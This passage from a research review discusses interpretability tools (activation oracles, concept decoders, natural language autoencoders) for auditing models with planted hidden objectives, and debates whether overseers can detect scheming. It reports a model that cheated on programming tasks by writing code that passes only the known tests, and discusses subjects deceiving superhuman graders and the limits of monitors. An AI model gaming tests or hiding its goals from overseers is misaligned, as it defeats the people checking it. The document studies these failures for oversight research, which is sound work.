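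The investigator sometimes failed even though it had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Transcript summaries described exactly this, but the investigator attributed it to flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, since testing one is easy.

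In these failures, the individual descriptions were good enough, but the investigator did not combine them. A more capable investigator might have made the connection, but Haiku was already more capable than its subject and still failed in 42% of runs with the best tool. Being generally more capable than the subject is therefore not enough. The runs do not show whether it is necessary, because they all used the same investigator. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity.

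### Decoders that answer questions about internal activity

The tool that did well on scepticism about regulation was an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in plain English as input and answers in text. With it, the investigator does not have to read long lists of features.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the subject and train a small set of additional weights. The question contains placeholder tokens, and an activation v from the subject goes in at each one. If h is the oracle's own internal state at that token, the new state is

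h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks by a factor of 20, so an unusually strong activation cannot drown out everything else.

The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about instructions the subject received, such as what tone it was told to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text the subject read, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the tokens the activations came from. This last task needs no human labels, so any text can supply more examples.

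Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on altered versions of the subject, without training the oracles further. Twenty of these versions played a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On three of the four kinds of test, oracles equalled or beat every other method, including methods that only questioned the subject. But they often guess wrong, and they answer just as readily when they have little evidence.

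An oracle's answer can also be correct but uninformative, because the oracle may have reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem as text inversion. If the oracle recovers the sentence "I lost my job today" and reports that the user is sad, the investigator learns nothing they couldn't have learned from the transcript. The paper also finds faults in two of the standard training tasks, and suggests using better conversations and activations from several layers at once.

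Asking about facts that are not in the text can rule out text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues taught subject models the biographies of 100 invented people, gave them only a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. Accuracy reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but this may be due to differences in training rather than the subject's size.

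An oracle gives no evidence for its answers, even when they are correct. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by putting a bottleneck between the subject and the decoder. An encoder turns the activity at each token into 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. The encoder never receives the question, and the decoder receives only the question and the concepts. Anyone who doubts an answer can look up which concepts were active. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B refused a harmful request, it typically cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, which makes the decoder's answer more credible but doesn't prove that liability caused the refusal.

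The newest design doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. With h for the original activation, ĥ for the rebuilt one and h̄ for the average activation, they measure success as

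1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E stands for an average over many activations. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Both models first learn from summaries of ordinary text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training them together raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Descriptions that allow a good reconstruction sometimes still contain false details, such as naming a king when the text mentions only his dynasty, although the general theme is usually right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens and check them by other means. They used this approach when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training data that paired English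 prompts with foreign-language replies.

They also returned to the 2025 model with the hidden objective. Auditing agents that used the new decoder found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and they did not need its training data. Two separate studies have found that access to this model's internals helped.

### The size of the decoders

All three designs use copies of the subject.

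| Decoder | Size relative to the subject | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | The same, plus a small set of added weights | More examples helped, and so did more varied ones |
| Predictive concept decoder | The same, plus about 3% for the encoder | Answers generally improved, but gains in how interpretable the concepts were began to level off after about 100 million tokens |
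| Natural language autoencoder | One full copy and one that stops partway through the layers | The score rose by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubled |

With these methods, the interpreter automatically grows with its subject, but so far the compute required has grown only in proportion to the subject's size. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle in 10 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter subject and in 90 GPU hours, on a slightly newer chip, for a 70-billion-parameter one.

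Using copies doesn't show that a decoder has to be as capable as its subject. A copy is convenient because its activations match the subject's, and that match mattered a lot in the earlier experiments. A much smaller decoder with a good translation between the two sets of activations might do nearly as well, but none of these three studies tried one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the text summaries used to get the decoder for its successor, Opus 4.6, started, which hints that a weaker model can contribute.

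### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Decoders that help in auditing games may not help with behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues tested an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which they chose because each had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the three improved Claude Opus 4.8's predictions.

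The difference may lie in what investigators have to find. A planted behaviour often concerns a topic, such as AI regulation, so a description that mentions the topic gives the investigator a lead. In ordinary conversations the topic is usually already visible, and investigators have to work out what caused what. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of their cases were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated misconduct might have a clearer internal representation. They still regard causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

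A statement that a model regarded a forbidden shortcut as legitimate should reassure developers only if the model would otherwise have avoided the shortcut, which is a causal claim. Most published case studies also don't compare the tool's results with those of an investigator who only read the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tool added.

### Whether oversight is a separate skill

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, which built predictive concept decoders, argued in 2026 that a good overseer doesn't have to be a generally capable model. He thinks people already need superhuman help with oversight, and that general-purpose chatbots will provide it only once they are superhuman themselves, which would be too late. He proposes instead to train specialist models on large amounts of data about the systems they oversee.

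His argument depends on findings being easier to check than to discover, as with the circuits described earlier. Finding a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice may take millions of attempts, but a judge can confirm that the advice is dangerous by reading it. Developers can then use the judge's verdict as a reward to train an investigator. Transluce trained investigators this way, searched more than 40 million tokens of inputs, and found responses that encouraged self-harm or reinforced users' delusions.

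Steinhardt expects no shortage of training data, because researchers can record the activity of a model's millions of neurons on trillions of tokens of text. They can also use some findings as data for others. For example, descriptions of features can help to explain why a behaviour occurred. He cites the specialised 8B explainer that outscored GPT-4 as direct evidence that a model can be better at oversight tasks without being more capable in general. If he is right, the capability threshold for oversight tasks could rise while the overseer's general ability stays well below the subject's.

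The AuditBench results support his starting point, because the investigator was much worse at thinking of the right hypothesis than at testing one. Specialised training might improve the first skill. But his method works best for discoveries that a single example can confirm. No single example can confirm that a model has no hidden objective, which is often what an auditor most wants to know.

In the online discussion of Steinhardt's argument, one reader asked what happens when findings are hard to check, such as cheating in code that fools expert programmers. Steinhardt replied that he hoped such properties would break down into simpler concepts that can be checked one at a time. An assistant that understood each concept and how they fit together could then follow reasoning that nobody can verify directly. Like the earlier case for factorisation, this depends on fitting the concepts together,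 which investigators in AuditBench often failed to do even when they had the relevant ones.

The same reader objected that Steinhardt seemed to assume a subject that isn't working against its overseer. As a subject becomes more capable, it could learn to deceive an overseer that is superhuman at grading answers. Using the overseer only for audits, not training, would give the subject less opportunity to learn how the overseer works, but the reader thought this would also make the overseer less useful. Christiano's argument about informed oversight leads to the same worry.

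Steinhardt answered that he hoped a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch a subject that schemes. To address worries about the overseer itself, he added that it could have far fewer parameters than the leading models, which makes strange emergent behaviour less likely. That is a reason to trust a small overseer's honesty, but not its ability to detect scheming by a much stronger subject. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues modelled contests between overseers and stronger systems and found that the overseers' chance of success fell as the capability gap widened.

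### One source of evidence among several

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. The argument is that a deceptive model can produce any output its overseers want to see, but faking its internal activity would be much harder. In 2025 Nanda wrote that he no longer accepts this argument. He still thinks outputs are an unreliable guide, but he expects internals to be unreliable too, even if the model doesn't try to disguise them.

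Nanda's reasons include the built-in errors of today's tools, superposition, which makes activity hard to separate, and the difficulty of proving that something is absent. An investigator who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. Nanda defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. When a reader mentioned a simple classifier that detects deception from activations with 95% to 99% accuracy, he replied that he would be shocked if such methods exceeded 99% accuracy in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

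Another reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem by running only that part, leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Nanda agreed that this might help but doubted that anyone could understand that much of a model. He also pointed out that a reconstruction can carry information nobody has noticed, for instance in the exact strength of each feature, so the understood part might contain more than its descriptions cover.

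Nanda would keep interpretability as one of several imperfect checks, which are useful together as long as they don't all fail on the same cases. If questioning misses 40% of hidden behaviours, an internal tool misses 60%, and their errors are independent, the two together miss 24%. Combining methods doesn't always bring this benefit, because in AuditBench, giving one investigator an additional tool sometimes distracted it from questions that would have worked. Using each method in a separate investigation might preserve more of the benefit.

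His forecast covers research by people, and he says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. He also thinks methods that would fail against a superintelligent system can be useful for the less capable systems that come first. For those systems, he considers it easier to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI has since reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

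## An experiment that could decide the question

An experiment that varies the sizes of both the subject and the interpreter could decide the question, because the two views predict different results. Researchers who vary only the subject can find that explanations get worse, but not how much more capable an interpreter would have to be to make up for it. If they vary only the interpreter, they can find the size at which explanations stop improving, but that size might be larger for a larger subject.

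Suppose researchers take subjects with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters from one model family, so that they differ in little besides size and capability. Interpreters of several sizes then explain each subject, and the researchers set a standard, such as 90% correct predictions. For a subject of size S, let E(S) be the size of the smallest interpreter that meets the standard. With both sizes in billions of parameters and logarithms to base 10, the researchers fit

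log E = a + b log S

which is the same as E = 10^a × S^b. When the subject becomes ten times as large, the interpreter has to become 10^b times as large.

A slope b near 0 means one interpreter is enough for every subject, which supports constant effort per part. If b is between 0 and 1, interpreters have to grow, but more slowly than subjects. If b is 1, they have to grow as fast as subjects, and if it is above 1, they have to grow faster. All the numbers in this table are invented.

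| E for a 1B subject | E for a 10B subject | E for a 100B subject | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 7B | 0 | 0.85 |
| 4B | 13B | 40B | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2B | 20B | 200B | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.1B | 1B | 10B | 1 | −1 |

Whether the interpreter has to be larger than its subject depends on both a and b. In the row where every subject needs a 7B interpreter, the interpreter is seven times the size of the smallest subject and a fourteenth the size of the largest. The last two rows both have a slope of 1, but the interpreter is twice the subject's size in one and a tenth of it in the other. A slope of 1 therefore shows that the threshold rises with subject size, but not that the interpreter must be larger than the subject. If b is below 1, subjects eventually become larger than the interpreters they need. In the row with a slope of 0.5, this happens at 16 billion parameters.

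### Choosing the standard

The result depends on how high the standard is set. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, with a 9B subject, the smallest explainer that reaches a median fuzzing score of 0.70 has at most 8 billion parameters. For a score of 0.75, the smallest has between 8 and 70 billion, and none of their explainers reached 0.80. Researchers should therefore fit the slope at several standards and report the cases where no interpreter passes. Such a failure could mean the interpreters were too weak, or that the parts have no accurate short description, as may be true of many neurons.

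The gaps between interpreter sizes limit the test's precision. If each interpreter is three times as large as the one before, the smallest that passes may be almost three times as large as necessary. Over a hundredfold range of subject sizes, this can shift the estimate of b by up to 0.24 in either direction. The test could then distinguish a slope of 0 from a slope of 1, but not a slope of 0 from a slope of 0.2.

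### Typical parts, hard parts and combinations

A single task would probably not decide the question, because the two views may imply the same result for easy tasks. Engels and colleagues modelled success at oversight as a function of both the overseer's and the overseen system's capability. For the same gap in general capability, their estimated success rates ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across four games. Researchers should therefore fit the slope separately for typical parts, for the hardest tenth of parts, and for predictions that require combining 2, 4 or 8 parts.

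Both sides could accept a slope near 0 on typical parts. Someone who expects large models to contain unfamiliar concepts can still expect most features to be about things like city names. The two sides disagree about the hardest tenth of parts, where unfamiliar concepts would produce a steeper slope.

Researchers would need to select that tenth using a different interpreter and different texts from those in the test. Otherwise the group would include features on which the tested interpreter scored badly only by chance. Some features are also hard only because examples are scarce. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with a score of 0, 18 were for features active on fewer than one token in 100,000. A larger interpreter might do no better on these, so every feature needs the same number of examples.

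In the combination task, the interpreter predicts how the subject's output changes when researchers switch off several parts together. If the effects simply add up, the interpreter needs only eight numbers for eight parts. If each effect depends on which other parts are active, two parts have 4 combinations to understand, four have 16 and eight have 256. If the constant-effort view is right, a small interpreter can work through these cases in steps, keeping notes. On the opposing view, the parts interact so much that the interpreter has to consider them all at once, and this problem gets worse in larger subjects.

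The interpreter should start with correct descriptions of the parts. Otherwise researchers could not tell errors of description from errors of combination.

Eight parts are harder to combine than two in a subject of any size, so a should be higher for eight parts on both views. The views differ on the slope, b. But even if b is 0 for every number of parts, the threshold could still rise with subject size if ordinary behaviour depends on more parts in larger subjects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that combining 2, 4 and 8 parts takes interpreters of 3, 6 and 12 billion parameters, whatever the subject's size. If ordinary behaviour depends on 2 parts in the 1B subject, 4 in the 10B subject and 8 in the 100B subject, the interpreter needed to explain it grows from 3 to 12 billion parameters, a slope of 0.3. Researchers would therefore also have to measure how many parts ordinary behaviour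 depends on in each subject.

### Controls

Researchers could create known answers by planting the same rule in subjects of every size. For example, they could train each subject to end a reply with a certain phrase only when the message is in French, mentions a boat and asks for a number. They would know the rule, but not how each subject carries it out. The test should also include natural behaviours, because a planted rule is equally simple for every subject and using only planted rules would favour a flat slope.

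Researchers can estimate how much of the slope comes from learning by fitting a second line to copies of the subject models with random weights and comparing the two slopes. Randomising only the sparse autoencoder is a much weaker control. When Paulo and colleagues did this, the features scored 0.55 on fuzzing, close to the 0.51 for random explanations. Features from fully untrained networks, however, can score about as well as those from trained ones.

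To account for computing time, the experiment needs two versions. In one, every interpreter reads the same material and answers once. In the other, every interpreter gets the same amount of computation, so a 7B model can make about ten attempts for each one by a 70B model. If the slope is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, a small interpreter can make up for its size with extra attempts. Giving an interpreter more examples may help less. Paulo and colleagues' 70B explainer scored 0.73 on fuzzing with 10 examples, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60.

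Even the amount of text is hard to match exactly. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), the explainer reads about 545 tokens per feature with one method and 687 with another, which the paper calls roughly matched. Its tests also include near misses, passages that almost activate the feature, which would help catch descriptions that are too broad.

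Similarity between interpreter and subject could create a slope of 1 by itself. If both come from the same model family, one interpreter is an exact copy of each subject, and copies have an advantage on some tasks. If only the copy meets the standard, E equals S at every size, so b is 1 and a is 0, even if general capability makes no difference. Researchers could use interpreters from another family, or choose interpreters whose activations are about equally similar to the subject's. They would have to pick a measure of similarity in advance, because different measures can give different results. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B's similarity to the 8B version was 21% when they compared activations directly, but 54% when they compared where the 8B model's features were active.

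The scorer must stay the same throughout the test, because van der Ben and colleagues found that scores generally depend heavily on the choice of scorer and wording. It also should not be a stronger language model, which might fill gaps in a weak explanation. Paulo and colleagues tried a scorer with only 400 million parameters, which converts explanations and passages into lists of numbers and checks whether the right passages are closest to the explanation. The median score was 0.64 for the 8B explainer, 0.67 for the 70B one, 0.70 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.71 for people. A 7-billion-parameter scorer of the same kind gave no significant improvement. However, the small scorer's results correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.32, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing), so it is too crude to use alone.

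A small scorer could also fail to understand a correct explanation of a large subject. Researchers can check for this by giving the scorer the true explanation of a planted mechanism. Training the scorer together with the explainer is also risky. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that coded explanations looked well grounded under a jointly trained evaluator but not under an independent one.

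Predictions of the subject's behaviour on new inputs avoid most of these problems, because researchers can check them by running the subject. Mayne and colleagues scored explanations by how much the explanations improved such predictions, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar test with people as well as language models.

Explanations can add less when the subject becomes easier to predict without them. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that makes a model's behaviour fit its stated rules, which raised the accuracy of predictions made without the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%. If explanations brought accuracy to 85% both before and after this training, they would remove 44% of the errors in the first case and only 30% in the second. Larger subjects might also be more predictable, so researchers should choose questions on which accuracy without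 explanations is equal across subject sizes.

A larger interpreter may also be better at guessing from the conversation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends tests that a good decoder can solve but that are hard for a monitor that sees only the text. It also warns that a decoder's training loss can fall steadily while the decoder learns only surface patterns of the text. A low loss would therefore be a poor standard for E.

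### What existing studies cover

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closest to this test. It trains a decoder from one model family to answer questions about the activations of models from other families, with a separate adapter to translate each subject's activations. One experiment used a 4B decoder on four subjects, and another used decoders of four sizes on an 8B subject. The scores measure how close in meaning the answers are to the correct ones.

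| Subject | 0.6B decoder | 4B decoder | 8B decoder | 14B decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | | 0.354 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.323 | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.388 |
| Gemma-3-12B | | 0.355 | | |
| Yi-1.5-34B | | 0.377 | | |

With a standard of 0.35, these scores are compatible with both views. The 4B decoder passes on every subject, so the slope could be 0. But the smallest decoder that passes on the 8B subject could have anywhere between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. If it has only slightly more than 0.6 billion, and the smallest that passes on the 34B subject has 4 billion, the slope would be about 1.3. The scores do show that a decoder can work on a subject more than eight times its size.

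The subjects also come from three families, the texts were at most 64 tokens long, and every subject got the same kinds of question. These questions test whether a decoder can recover a fact or topic from an activation, and they don't get harder as the subject becomes more capable. The 4B decoder did take less compute to train. One pass through both training stages took 14.3 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 when a 12B subject decoded its own activations.

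Other studies fill further parts of the grid.

| Study | Subjects | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 9B | 8B, 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people |
| Li and colleagues | Mainly 8B | 8B and 70B |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Several, including 8B and 70B | A trained copy of each subject |
| *Train the Model, Not the Reader* | Up to 160 million parameters | 0.5B and 3B |

Interpreters are often copies of the subject. The decoders in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), for instance, share all their weights with the subject except for two small sets of added weights. Such studies test only interpreters the same size as the subject. The scaling experiments by Madsen and colleagues cover a wide range of subjects, but they measure properties built into those subjects and do not compare interpreters of different sizes.

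Existing studies cover the combination task least. Paulo and colleagues explained features one at a time, and each question in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* was about a single activation. Li and colleagues come close to proposing the two-way test when they leave for future work the question of how the explainer's capacity, the subject's complexity and the task's difficulty affect a model's advantage in explaining itself.

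The most useful missing results are for large subject models with much smaller interpreters. Researchers could start with the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as subjects and use interpreters from another family. With only the two smaller subjects, and interpreters each three times the size of the last, the slope would be uncertain by about ±0.5. Adding the 405B model would reduce this to about ±0.3.
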